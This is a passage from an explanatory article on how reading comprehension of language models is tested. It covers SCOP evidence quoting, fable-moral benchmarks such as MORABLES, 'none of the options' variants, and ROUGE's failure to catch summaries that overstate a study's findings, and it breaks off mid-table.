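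Another technique is to ask the model to recite the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) applies it to psychological questionnaires. On a 40-item questionnaire about personal values, GPT-4o reproduced the key information with a success rate of 58 percent, compared with 88 percent for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Reading exams are longer and may be harder to memorize, but if newer models are generally better at reproducing published tests, their scores on old exams become less informative just as they approach 100 percent. Failing to recite a test is weaker evidence than succeeding, since a model may recognize the right answer to a question it can't reproduce.

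New or secret questions avoid most of these difficulties, so the small Discourse Comprehension Test is useful alongside exams with thousands of questions. But such questions are hard to keep secret for long. To test GPT-4 through Copilot, Shultz and colleagues had to send all 11 stories to a company that also trains language models.

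## Whether models can point to the sentences that support an answer

Exams give a model full credit for a right answer, however it got there. One remedy is to make the model also quote its evidence. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with four models from mid-2024. It illustrates the problem with a short passage about *Hannibal and Scipio*, a play from 1635. The passage's first sentence names the author, Thomas Nabbes, and its last begins "Thomas was educated at Exeter College". A careful reader needs both sentences to say where the play's author was educated. But only the last sentence mentions education, so a model could find the answer by matching the word "educated", without working out who wrote the play.

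### Five tasks and how the models did

SCOP has 4,682 samples, divided among five skills:

| Skill | What the model has to do | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Answer a question and quote the one sentence that supports the answer | 1,535 |
| Inferring | Answer a question and quote all the sentences that together support the answer | 1,661 |
| Connecting | Fill gaps in a text from a list of sentences, some of which don't belong | 794 |
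| Organizing | Put subheadings in the right places | 254 |
| Selecting | Pick out the key sentences | 438 |

The samples come from 12 datasets, including RACE, with one collection of research papers counted twice. Xiao and colleagues tried to remove every question that GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B could answer without seeing the document.

"Inferring" has a narrower meaning here than in "inference question", because Xiao and colleagues also tried to exclude questions that need outside knowledge. For example, they left out a question about a story in which an old man gives a king a huge orange and gets a lot of money for it. A rich man then gives the king a gold cup, hoping for even more, and gets the orange. To say whether the rich man was happy in the end, the reader has to know how people feel when they don't get what they wanted. SCOP therefore tests bridging inferences and tries to avoid gap-filling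 ones.

The scores for locating and inferring depend only on the quoted sentences, not on the answer. The quoted sentences must match the key exactly. For the question about Marta's order at the end of June, the key would be sentences 2, 5 and 6 of the bakery passage. A model would get no credit for quoting only 2 and 5, or for quoting all six sentences.

These are the percentages of exact matches, averaged over the datasets for each skill. The last row is a reasoning model from January 2025, which Xiao and colleagues tested separately:

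| Model | Locating | Inferring | Connecting | Organizing | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 93.2 | 31.6 | 52.8 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1 | 46.5 | 25.4 | 30.4 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 33.9 | 41.8 | 31.7 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.4 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 28.2 | 12.1 |

Every model nearly always found the right sentence when there was only one, but failed more than half the time when there were several. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models are far from reading like experts, but SCOP has no human baseline to show how an expert would score. Three people checked 50 samples from each dataset and unanimously accepted only 81 percent as valid, so even a perfect reader would probably lose some marks.

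### Right answers with wrong evidence

Xiao and colleagues define an inconsistency score, which is the share of all samples where the model gives the right answer but the wrong supporting sentences. Suppose that a model takes two tests of 100 questions each:

| | Locating | Inferring |
|---|---|---|
| Right sentences | 95 | 40 |
| Wrong sentences, right answer | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong sentences, wrong answer | 3 | 45 |
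| Inconsistency score | 2% | 15% |

The inconsistency score is 7.5 times as high for inferring questions as for locating questions, but the model also quoted the wrong sentences 12 times as often for inferring questions. When it quoted the wrong sentences, it still answered correctly on 40 percent of locating questions (2 out of 5) and 25 percent of inferring questions (15 out of 60).

GPT-4o's actual results follow the same pattern. Its inconsistency score was 2.3 percent on locating questions and 18.3 percent on inferring questions, and it quoted wrong sentences on about 5 percent and 66 percent of them, respectively. Dividing the scores by those figures shows that when it quoted wrong sentences, it still answered correctly about 47 percent of the time on locating questions and 28 percent on inferring questions. The same calculation for the other three models gives 63 to 66 percent for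 locating and 20 to 37 percent for inferring. Xiao and colleagues take the higher inconsistency scores as a sign that models become less reliable as comprehension gets harder, but the scores rise because the models get the evidence wrong much more often, even though they are less likely to answer correctly when they do.

### Shortcuts or strict marking?

After looking at the failures, Xiao and colleagues suggest that models are "slacking off", taking shortcuts when they can't find all the supporting sentences. This is plausible for questions like the one about *Hannibal and Scipio*. Many of the inferring questions come from *HotpotQA* (2018), whose questions are each meant to require two Wikipedia articles, but its creators judged that about 6 percent of a sample needed only one. Word overlap may also explain one of GPT-4o's organizing mistakes, in which it put the subheading "How methane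 is measured" one sentence too late, right before a sentence containing the word "measurements".

But a model can also disagree with the key for good reasons. One SCOP question asks whether Lance King and Han Seung-yeon are both heavy metal vocalists. The key consists of a sentence about Han's girl group and a sentence from the article on King that describes him as an American heavy metal vocalist. Another article in the document, about King's first solo album, describes him the same way. A model that quoted the sentence from the album article instead would have good evidence for the right answer, but SCOP would count it as inconsistent. Even the key for Marta's order is debatable, because the question already mentions the order and a reader could reasonably leave out sentence 6.

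People disagree about evidence too. *HotpotQA* compared crowd workers with each other on 1,000 questions. Their answers matched 83.6 percent of the time and their supporting sentences 61.5 percent, but both matched only 52.3 percent of the time. So on 31.3 percent of the questions, workers gave matching answers with different evidence. The highest inconsistency score among SCOP's four main models was 22.5 percent, though the comparison is loose because SCOP uses only some of the HotpotQA questions and averages them with two other datasets. Still, it seems unlikely that the workers took shortcuts on almost a third of the questions. *HotpotQA* offers the simpler explanation that choosing evidence is more subjective than answering.

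Some of SCOP's evidence labels may also be wrong. RACE has none, so Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini pick the supporting sentences, and kept those that a program for comparing sentence meanings also picked. The method got F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.96 on two datasets that already had evidence labels. F1 reaches 1 only if the method misses no supporting sentences and adds no wrong ones. Those are good scores, but under exact matching a single mislabelled sentence makes a correct response count as a failure.

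A RACE passage about black ducks shows how debatable these labels can be. The question is what a team of researchers hopes to find out with its new night vision scope, and the answer is what the ducks do at night. The labels require two sentences as support, one about the lack of information on the ducks' nights and one about the clear pictures from the scope, but many readers would accept the first alone. All four main models scored lower on RACE than on HotpotQA, even though the RACE passages are only about a quarter as long. Poor labels would explain the lower scores, but the RACE questions may also be harder.

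Xiao and colleagues also gave the models the full set of supporting sentences. All four then answered more questions correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the most, by about 13 points. This shows that finding the evidence matters, but not how the models had answered without help. Removing a necessary sentence would test this better. If a model still answered "Exeter College" without the sentence that names the playwright, it would have to be using a shortcut or its memory.

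### Making an inference without reporting it

A model could also infer the answer correctly but report its evidence badly. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, found signs of this in eight models. Three experts marked the sentences needed to check each of 776 statements from an extended version of RACE.

One task was to decide whether the passage contradicts a statement that isn't true or leaves the matter open. GPT-4o scored 85.5 out of 100 on this, but 44.6 on another task, which was to count the sentences needed to check a statement. These are macro-F1 scores, which give every category equal weight, so a rare count of sentences matters as much as a common one. When measured by the share of correct responses, GPT-4o still did worse at counting, but by a much smaller margin, with 71.9 percent compared with 87.8 percent on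 the first task. Random guessing would also do worse at counting, because that task has more than two possible answers.

When GPT-4o had to name the sentences that support an answer, it left out necessary sentences more often than it added unnecessary ones. Of the sentences it chose, 89 percent were on the experts' list, but it found only 79 percent of the sentences on that list. SCOP's exact matching scores a response that misses one sentence the same as a response that cites only irrelevant sentences.

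Hwang and colleagues give an example from a story about an island where the feelings live. In sentence 15, Love asks Sadness to let her come along. Sadness replies in sentence 16, "Oh...Love, I am so sad that I need to be by myself!" The statement to check is that Sadness wanted to stay alone. The experts marked both sentences as necessary, because sentence 16 doesn't name the speaker.

GPT-4o looked up both sentences and noted that the words in sentence 16 were Sadness's reply. It then concluded that the statement needs only one sentence to support it, because sentence 16 "explicitly mentions Sadness's need to be by herself". But the speaker in sentence 16 only says "I". GPT-4o had correctly made the bridging inference that "I" refers to Sadness, but it ignored that step when counting the sentences needed. A test based only on the evidence it cited would wrongly suggest that it hadn't made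 the inference.

Hwang and colleagues describe this as a lack of metacognitive awareness, meaning awareness of one's own reasoning. That may be reading too much into the result, because their rules required the experts to make fine distinctions. For example, a statement counts as needing one sentence if a pronoun clearly refers to someone the passage mentions often. All three experts agreed on the full set of labels for only 53 percent of the statements, although these labels also covered how far each statement reworded the passage. More reasoning also didn't help the one model they tested for this. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 62.6 with its thinking mode on and 65.4 with it off when sorting statements by whether they need one sentence, several sentences or information that the passage lacks.

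A model can quote a real sentence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, a mistake that SCOP's evidence score would not catch. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), four newer models answered questions about firms from the firms' public records and had to quote their evidence word for word. After the researchers set aside every answer with a quotation that didn't appear in the cited record, only 49 to 73 percent of the remaining answers were right, depending on the model.

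### Key sentences as a test of the main idea

Of SCOP's five tasks, selecting key sentences is the closest to a main-idea question. A model that can reduce a text to its macrostructure should be able to pick the sentences that express that macrostructure, but it is difficult to decide which sentences those are.

For news articles, SCOP uses labels from *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024). Annotators read an article and a short summary of it, then marked every sentence in the article that would be useful for writing the summary. The summaries came from either the news outlet or an older summarization program. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well. For expository text, Xiao and colleagues used the introductions of computational linguistics papers. For each sentence in a paper's abstract, a program labelled the most similar sentence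 in the introduction as a key sentence.

On average, the four models matched the key for 18.4 percent of the news articles and 10.6 percent of the introductions. GPT-4o did best on both, at 22.4 and 12.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues classify news as narrative and suggest that the models did better on it because narratives are easier to understand as a whole.

The number of key sentences could also explain the difference in scores between news articles and introductions. In the examples Xiao and colleagues print, the news article has three key sentences and the introduction has four. Suppose a model has a 57 percent chance of finding each key sentence, independently of the others, and never adds a wrong one. It would match the whole answer key for 0.57³, or 19 percent, of the news articles and 0.57⁴, or 11 percent, of the introductions. These are almost exactly the observed averages, even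 though this model understands both kinds of text equally well. Xiao and colleagues define the task as choosing a given number of sentences, but the prompt they print doesn't include the number, and having to guess it would lower the scores further.

The other tasks don't show a consistent advantage for narratives either. On the connecting task, the models averaged 60 percent on texts classed as narrative and 33 percent on research papers, but the printed "narrative" example is a list of tips for becoming more confident. On the organizing task, they scored 37 percent on how-to articles, which count as expository, and 28 percent on climate news.

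The keys are open to dispute. One news article, about a driver who wrecks a Porsche, opens with "Not everyone should be behind the wheel of a $50,000 car", which is arguably its main idea. The key leaves this sentence out but includes the next one, which begins "That's one lesson to take away". It also includes a sentence about the wreck waiting for a tow truck, but not the one in which the car hits the concrete median. A reader who chose only the opening sentence and the collision would score zero despite having a good grasp of the story.

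Models may also be better at using important information than at identifying it on request. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models summarized documents in 10 to 200 words and researchers tracked which information remained in the shorter summaries. GPT-4o's priorities were almost identical from one run to the next. But when the researchers asked it to rate the importance of each type of information from 1 to 5, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.50 with what it had put in its summaries (1 would be perfect agreement). Experts' ratings often differed too, with an average correlation with each other of 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. If experts disagree this much about what matters in a scientific text, a model can miss the key sentences of a research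 paper and still have a defensible view of its main idea.

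## Choosing the moral of a fable

A fable usually comes with a moral that states its main idea, so a tester can use the moral as the answer key. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables with their morals, mostly from Aesop and later writers in the same tradition. The fables average 133 words and the morals 12. A model reads each fable without its moral and picks the moral from five options, so this is a main-idea question whose answer the text implies but does not state.

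A moral goes a step beyond the macrostructure. In "The Wolf and the Crane", a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who will take it out. A crane removes it with her long beak. When she asks for the reward, the wolf calls her ungrateful, because she got her head out of his mouth unharmed. The macrostructure is something like "A crane did a wolf a dangerous favour, and he refused to reward her". The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked". To reach it, the reader has to replace the wolf with everyone like him and turn the event into advice.

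According to Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, choosing a moral is hard for a machine because it has to understand abstract concepts such as wickedness, see how events relate to each other, and know which behaviour the story approves of. The last of these matters in the crane's story, where the wolf has the final word and the reader has to see that he is in the wrong.

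### Four wrong morals

Marcuzzo and colleagues used a different recipe for each of the four distractors. They don't label the options for this fable, but the recipes probably match up like this:

| Option | Recipe |
|---|---|
| "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." | The fable's own moral |
| "There is nothing more valuable than liberty." | The moral of another fable with similar characters |
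| "Unity is mankind's greatest good, while ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing." | The moral of another fable, plus adjectives that describe this fable's characters |
| "Gratitude can turn pain into promise." | Written by GPT-4o from a list of the characters' traits, without the story |
| "Desperation can turn foes into allies." | Written by GPT-4o from the first tenth of the story's sentences |

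The last two rows could be the other way round, but the prompt for the opening-only moral included a sample answer, "Fear can lead to unexpected alliances", that closely resembles the line about desperation.

Some surface cues in the options point toward the right answer, and others point away from it. Word overlap favours the line about gratitude, which echoes the wolf's pain, his promises and the word "ungrateful", while the right answer shares only "reward" with the story. The line about unity is so garbled that a reader could reject it without knowing the fable. A test-taker might also notice that GPT-4o's two lines follow the same pattern, in which one thing "can turn" another into a third.

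Five native English speakers with graduate-level education checked the questions. In a trial on 20 fables, some deliberately ambiguous, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.6 to 0.75. Kappa is (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. With five options, *e* is about 0.2, so the annotators must have agreed on roughly 68 to 80 percent of the answers. Two of them then answered each question in the full set. The researchers reviewed the questions that both got wrong and replaced at least one option for 152 fables, about a fifth of the total, including some morals that reflected outdated values.

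This procedure can keep a question that one of its two annotators got wrong. Marcuzzo and colleagues don't report how many questions the annotators answered correctly, so there is no human baseline. A careful reader may not be able to score 100 percent.

### Scores on the five-option test

The 11 models date from 2023 to early 2025. Each saw one worked example before it answered. The table gives the percentage of fables for which a model chose the right moral and each of the two distractors that GPT-4o wrote:

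| Model | Right moral | Opening-only moral | Traits-only moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.6 | 14.6 | 10.0 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56.9 | 16.2 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8 | 27.5 | 16.8 |
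| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.4 | 29.3 | 20.4 |

Random guessing would score 20 percent. Mistral 7B did only a little better and chose the opening-only moral slightly more often than the right one. The two top models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, differed by about six fables, which is too few to mean anything. GPT-4o wrote two of the distractors, which might have helped or hurt it, but Claude's similar score suggests that this made little difference. Without the worked example, GPT-4o scored 78.0 percent and Claude 81.0.

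In a preliminary test, Marcuzzo and colleagues had GPT-4o write the opposite of each moral in nearly the same words, such as "Appearances are truthful" for "Appearances are deceptive". GPT-4o picked the real moral 97.6 percent of the time with the fable and 89.8 percent without it. Real morals are sensible and often well-known sayings, and their opposites mostly aren't. The researchers sensibly left the opposites out of the main test. However, they don't report how models do on the five-option questions without the fable, and a model that recognizes proverbs could well beat the 20 percent expected from guessing there too.

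### Morals that fit only the opening

The moral based only on the story's opening was the most common wrong answer for all 11 models, by a clear margin for all but Llama 3.1 8B. It made up about half of GPT-4o's mistakes, compared with a quarter if the mistakes were spread evenly over the four distractors. Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the start of a story and don't take the whole plot into account.

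Neglecting the ending would be a serious fault in a reader of fables, because their plots tend to turn there. "Desperation can turn foes into allies" fits the wolf and the crane until the crane asks for her reward. A reader who chose that moral would have followed most of the events but missed the point. Kieras's experiment with theme sentences showed a similar weakness in people.

However, the choice of distractor is weak evidence of such a habit. GPT-4o wrote the opening-only moral from part of the story, usually its first sentence, so it is more likely to suit the fable than a moral borrowed from elsewhere. An automatic check flagged about 25 percent of the opening-only morals and 15 percent of the traits-only morals as close to the true one. The researchers then reviewed the flagged morals by hand, but the opening-only morals they kept may still be better answers on the whole. Even a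 model that read every word with equal care would pick the most plausible distractor when it made a mistake.

The test with opposite morals gives mixed results on this point. Four of five models scored 0.9 to 2.3 points lower when they saw only the fable's first sentence than when they saw no fable, while GPT-4o scored 5.5 points higher.

### Altered fables

Models have probably seen these fables and their morals in training, because both are all over the web. To make recall harder, Marcuzzo and colleagues swapped characters for similar ones, so that a mountain in labour became a volcano and its newborn mouse became a rat. They also gave characters adjectives from another fable and added that fable's moral to the options. Finally, they put a tautology such as "It is what it is" at the start or end of the story and added a matching moral, in this case "Accept things as they are", to the options.

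| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 73.6 |
| Characters swapped | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Adjectives added | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Empty sentence at the start | 79.8 | 73.6 |
| Empty sentence at the end | 80.0 | 68.9 |
| Empty sentences at both ends | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| All of these together | 71.7 | 63.1 |

With every change in place, GPT-4o's score fell by 12.3 points, or about 87 fables. It chose one of the three added morals 11.2 percent of the time, which can account for most of the loss. Having more options matters less. When the researchers cut the list from eight options back to five by removing the least tempting ones, GPT-4o scored 73.1 percent.

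Marcuzzo and colleagues think the drop in scores may be a sign of memorization. But if models remembered which animals go with which moral, swapping the animals should have lowered scores the most, and it lowered GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points and Llama's by 1.5. A model could still recognize the fable of the mountain and the mouse with different characters, as many people would. Only tests on new stories, which the researchers also suggest, could show whether memorization is the cause.

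The empty sentences also test whether models give too much weight to openings, and the results mostly suggest that they give more weight to endings. GPT-4o chose the matching moral for 2.8 percent of fables when the sentence was at the start and 4.9 percent when it was at the end. For Llama, the figures were 2.2 and 9.5 percent. The paper describes GPT-4o as favouring the start, but its own results show this in only two of the four versions with a sentence at both ends, and by no more than 0.3 points.

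The ending's influence on the choice of moral may not reflect poor comprehension, because fabulists and their translators often put the moral in the last line. A reader who finds "Patterns persist as patterns" there could reasonably take this odd sentence for the moral and look for an option with the same meaning. Some people would probably do the same, but nobody tested the altered fables on people.

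### True or false

In another variant, the model sees one moral at a time and must judge whether it is the moral of the fable. The 709 fables have five options each, which gives 3,545 statements, 709 true and 2,836 false. GPT-4o judged 81.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 84.0 percent on the five-option test. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a program that always answered "false" would get 80 percent on this variant.

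Two other measures are more informative. Recall is the share of true morals that the model accepts, and precision is the share of accepted morals that are true. GPT-4o had a recall of 91.6 percent and a precision of 51.8 percent. It therefore accepted 0.916 × 709, or about 649, of the true morals. Those 649 were 51.8 percent of everything it accepted, so it accepted about 1,253 morals in total, and about 604 of them were wrong:

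| | GPT-4o answered "true" | GPT-4o answered "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True morals | 649 | 60 | 709 |
| Wrong morals | 604 | 2,232 | 2,836 |

GPT-4o was much better than the program that always answers "false", although their accuracy was nearly equal. It accepted 92 percent of the true morals and rejected 79 percent of the wrong ones, for an average of 85 percent, while the program would average 50. Still, nearly half of the morals GPT-4o accepted were wrong. Mistral 7B accepted almost every moral, so it had the highest recall of any model, 96.9 percent, but a precision of 22.3 percent. o3-mini had the highest accuracy, 83.3 percent. It accepted fewer wrong morals than GPT-4o (about 440) but also rejected a fifth of the true ones.

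GPT-4o accepted 604 wrong morals, but it didn't necessarily misread the fable each time. The annotators had checked that the true moral was the best of five, not that each of the others was false by itself. If someone asked whether "Desperation can turn foes into allies" is the moral of the crane's story, a reader who hadn't seen a better one might well agree. The variant shows that GPT-4o often relies on comparison to find the right moral, but it doesn't show how many of the 604 a person would have accepted.

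### Rejecting every option

The best-known way to prevent the comparison is to remove the right answer. Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the true moral of each of the 709 fables with "None of the other options", which became the right choice. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) introduced this method in *None of the Others*. They reasoned that the phrase is unrelated in wording and meaning to the question, so a model can't reach it by association and has to rule out every other option.

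Scores fell sharply, with GPT-4o doing best at 30.1 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet getting 17.3 percent, less than random guessing would. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had found much smaller losses for the same models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where GPT-4o fell from 84 to 58 percent and Claude from 86 to 40. A wrong moral is harder to dismiss than a false answer to a factual question, because it is still a sensible saying and may partly fit the story.

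Part of the problem also appears in multiple-choice tasks unrelated to fables. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that calculated an answer, found that no option matched, and recalculated repeatedly to reach a listed number when they should have chosen "None of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that scores on multiple-choice benchmarks fell from about 63 to 28.5 percent when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, and draws a parallel with human test-takers. The phrase is seldom the right answer in ordinary exams, so anyone who has seen many exams has some reason to avoid it.

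Marcuzzo and colleagues tried to separate this reluctance from honest mistakes. Whenever a model wrongly chose a moral over "none", they looked up what it had said about that moral in the true/false variant. If it had called the moral false, it contradicted itself. The last column of the table follows from the other two:

| Model | Chose "none" (right) | Contradictions, % of wrong choices | Contradictions, % of all fables |
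|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.3 | 16.3 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.5 | 18.1 | 13.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 44.3 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.4 | 49.2 | 40.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.3 | 37.7 | 31.2 |

According to the paper's summary, the best models refute their own answers in roughly 20 percent of cases. That figure is a share of the wrong choices in this variant, not of all the fables. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 106 of its 496 wrong choices. A low rate doesn't prove that a model reads well. Mistral 7B contradicted itself in under 1 percent of its wrong choices because it had called nearly every moral true.

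By the same counts, most of GPT-4o's fall from 84 percent comes from distractors it had accepted, rather than from reluctance to choose "none". If it had chosen "none" every time it instead picked a moral it had called false, it would have gained 106 fables and scored 45 percent. For the other 390 fables, it had already accepted the wrong moral when judging it alone, so choosing that moral over "none" was at least consistent. Reluctance had a larger effect on Claude, since the same correction would raise its score from 17 to about 48 percent.

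Some newer models still fail to choose "none of the above" when it is the right answer. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions missing a necessary piece of information, which made "none of the above" correct. GPT-5.1-mini was among the models with large drops in accuracy, especially in Chinese. Choosing the right answer doesn't prove understanding. Several models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, were right on more than 85 percent of the English questions but gave sound reasons on only 8 to 30 percent.

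### Size and reasoning

Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that performance on fables depends mainly on model size, not reasoning ability. Their evidence is that o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 66.3 percent, well below GPT-4o. But o3-mini is also a small model, as they acknowledge, so we can't use its low score to separate the effects of size and reasoning ability.

Two DeepSeek models allow a fairer comparison, because DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on the same base as V3, with the same number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). R1 scored 77.0 percent and V3 70.6. A gap of 6.4 points on 709 fables is unlikely to be chance, although the researchers ran R1 only once. R1 also chose "none" more often when that was the correct answer, and contradicted itself far less. On the true/false variant, R1 was less accurate than V3, at 76.1 percent against 81.3, because it accepted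 more wrong morals along with more true ones.

Size also matters, since no model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 50 percent, but it doesn't explain all the differences. Qwen 2.5 7B beat the similarly sized Mistral 7B by 18 points, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion. The makers of the three highest-scoring models don't publish their sizes. The results fit the weaker claim that written-out reasoning can help a large model find a moral but isn't enough for a small one.

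### More than one moral

Every score so far was computed as if each fable had one right moral. Many morals were added long after the fable was first told. Aesop's "The Wolf and the Raven" had none until Roger L'Estrange, an English translator, added one in 1692. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, point out that "The Ant and the Grasshopper" can teach that hard work is rewarded, or that those who have plenty should share. Either lesson fits the whole story, and the choice depends on whether the reader sides with the ant.

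A test can allow for this by letting models write their own morals. Marcuzzo and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 do so, and annotators rated the results from 1 (unrelated to the story's message) to 5 (a perfect fit). The averages were 3.83, 3.76 and 3.66, somewhat below 4, which meant a good fit that missed part of the message. Llama was nearly level with the other two, though it had scored ten points lower than them on the five-option test. Ratings varied widely between fables, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The annotators didn't rate the traditional morals on the same scale, so it is unclear whether those would have scored higher.

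The ratings also correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.35) with how closely a moral matched the original, as measured by BERTScore, a program that compares the meanings of two texts. Some of this is due to the annotators' taste. In one fable, a rooster crows over his victory and an eagle carries him off. The traditional moral is "Pride goes before destruction". All three models wrote something equivalent, but the annotators preferred Claude's "The proud are often brought low" to the plainer versions. In other cases, a model stayed too close to the plot. For a fable whose moral is "Straws show how the wind blows", one model wrote that strangers' opinions of a person reflect those of people closer to that person. This fits the events but misses the general point that small signs reveal larger facts.

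Wu and Piper used no answer key. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected 588 morals from people who spoke those languages. Morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer in meaning to the human morals than the human morals were to each other. In a survey with more than 2,100 choices, readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones. The study used novels rather than fables, and polished wording may have swayed the readers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't identify what a story is about.

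Results for the newest models are scarce. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ratings of its own work predict its mistakes. It gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 38 tasks, one of which was an older set of fable questions. The paper classes the fables among tasks with subjective answers. On those tasks, a right answer got a better rating than a wrong one about 63 percent of the time at best, compared with 74 percent on tasks with objective answers (50 percent would be chance). The subjective group also includes questions about ethics and emotions, so the figure may not hold for fables alone.

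The morals that people and models give differ most in variety. Wu and Piper found that people's morals for the same story varied widely, even within one language, while the larger models repeatedly used common themes such as security and kindness. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. A test with a single traditional answer can't detect this narrowness and may even reward it, because the most familiar lesson is often the one in the answer key.

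## Summaries that overstate a study's main finding

When a model writes a summary, it has no options to choose from, so it must state the main point in its own words, as in the free-text version of the fable test. Research papers make this harder because a finding holds under conditions, such as who took part and for how long, and a summary has room for only some of them. Here is a made-up abstract:

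> At two clinics in Norway, 180 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild insomnia took part in an eight-week trial. Half went for a thirty-minute walk every evening. By the last week, 60 percent of the walkers usually fell asleep within half an hour, compared with 40 percent of the others. The two groups slept equally long. Four walkers reported knee pain.

A one-sentence summary could fail in three ways:

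- **A false statement:** "The walkers slept longer than the others."
- **A true statement that is not the main point:** "Four walkers reported knee pain."
- **The main point stated too broadly:** "Evening walks help people fall asleep."

The last sentence may well be true, but this trial can't show it, because nobody in it was under 60 or had severe insomnia.

Plainly false statements seem fairly rare. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a model had written about the contributions of 50 machine-learning papers. They found 91.7 percent fully supported and the rest partly supported. Models leave out important points more often, at least when summarizing conversations. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 96 out of 100 for faithfulness but 70 for completeness.

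### What word-overlap scores miss

Researchers have long graded summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The simplest version counts single words. If the summary has *c* words, the reference has *r*, and they share *m*, its F1 score is 2*m*/(*c* + *r*).

Suppose the reference is "Older adults with mild insomnia fell asleep faster after evening walks in a small trial". That is 15 words. Four summaries would score as follows:

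| Summary | Verdict | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults with mild insomnia fell asleep slower after evening walks in a small trial. | False | 14 of 15 | 0.93 |
| Four older adults with mild insomnia reported knee pain after evening walks in a small trial. | Not the main point | 12 of 16 | 0.77 |
| Older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster after evening walks. | Too broad | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
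| In a small trial, people over 60 who slept badly dropped off sooner if they had walked that evening. | Faithful | 5 of 19 | 0.29 |

The only good summary gets the lowest ROUGE score. A minor detail scores well because it involves the same people, treatment and setting as the main finding. An overly broad claim scores well because broadening the finding takes only a few small changes, and ROUGE gives "mild" no more weight than "a". Here, the changes are dropping "mild" and "in a small trial" and turning "fell" into "fall".

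ROUGE can miss false statements for the same reason. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to make some reference summaries false by changing a few words in every sentence, and their ROUGE scores barely fell. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), ROUGE scores had almost no correlation with human labels of misleading content (between −0.09 and 0.06).

The Pyramid method, which *Summarizing Speech* (2025) mentions as an improvement, compares units of content instead of words. A unit has more weight if more of the human-written references include it, so mentioning the knee pain would add little to a summary's score. But "evening walks help people fall asleep" could still get credit for the main unit. To catch a claim that is too broad, someone has to compare its scope with that of the source.

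### Three shifts in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made that comparison for ten models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from broader journals such as *Nature*, along with 100 full medical articles. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. Two experts marked each text as "generalized" if any claim about the results was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

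For the trial of evening walks, the three shifts would look like this:

| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | In a trial of 180 older adults with mild insomnia, 60 percent of those who took evening walks usually fell asleep within half an hour, compared with 40 percent of the others. |
| From quantified to generic | Older adults with mild insomnia fall asleep faster if they take evening walks. |
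| From past to present tense | 60 percent of older adults with mild insomnia who take evening walks usually fall asleep within half an hour, compared with 40 percent of those who don't. |
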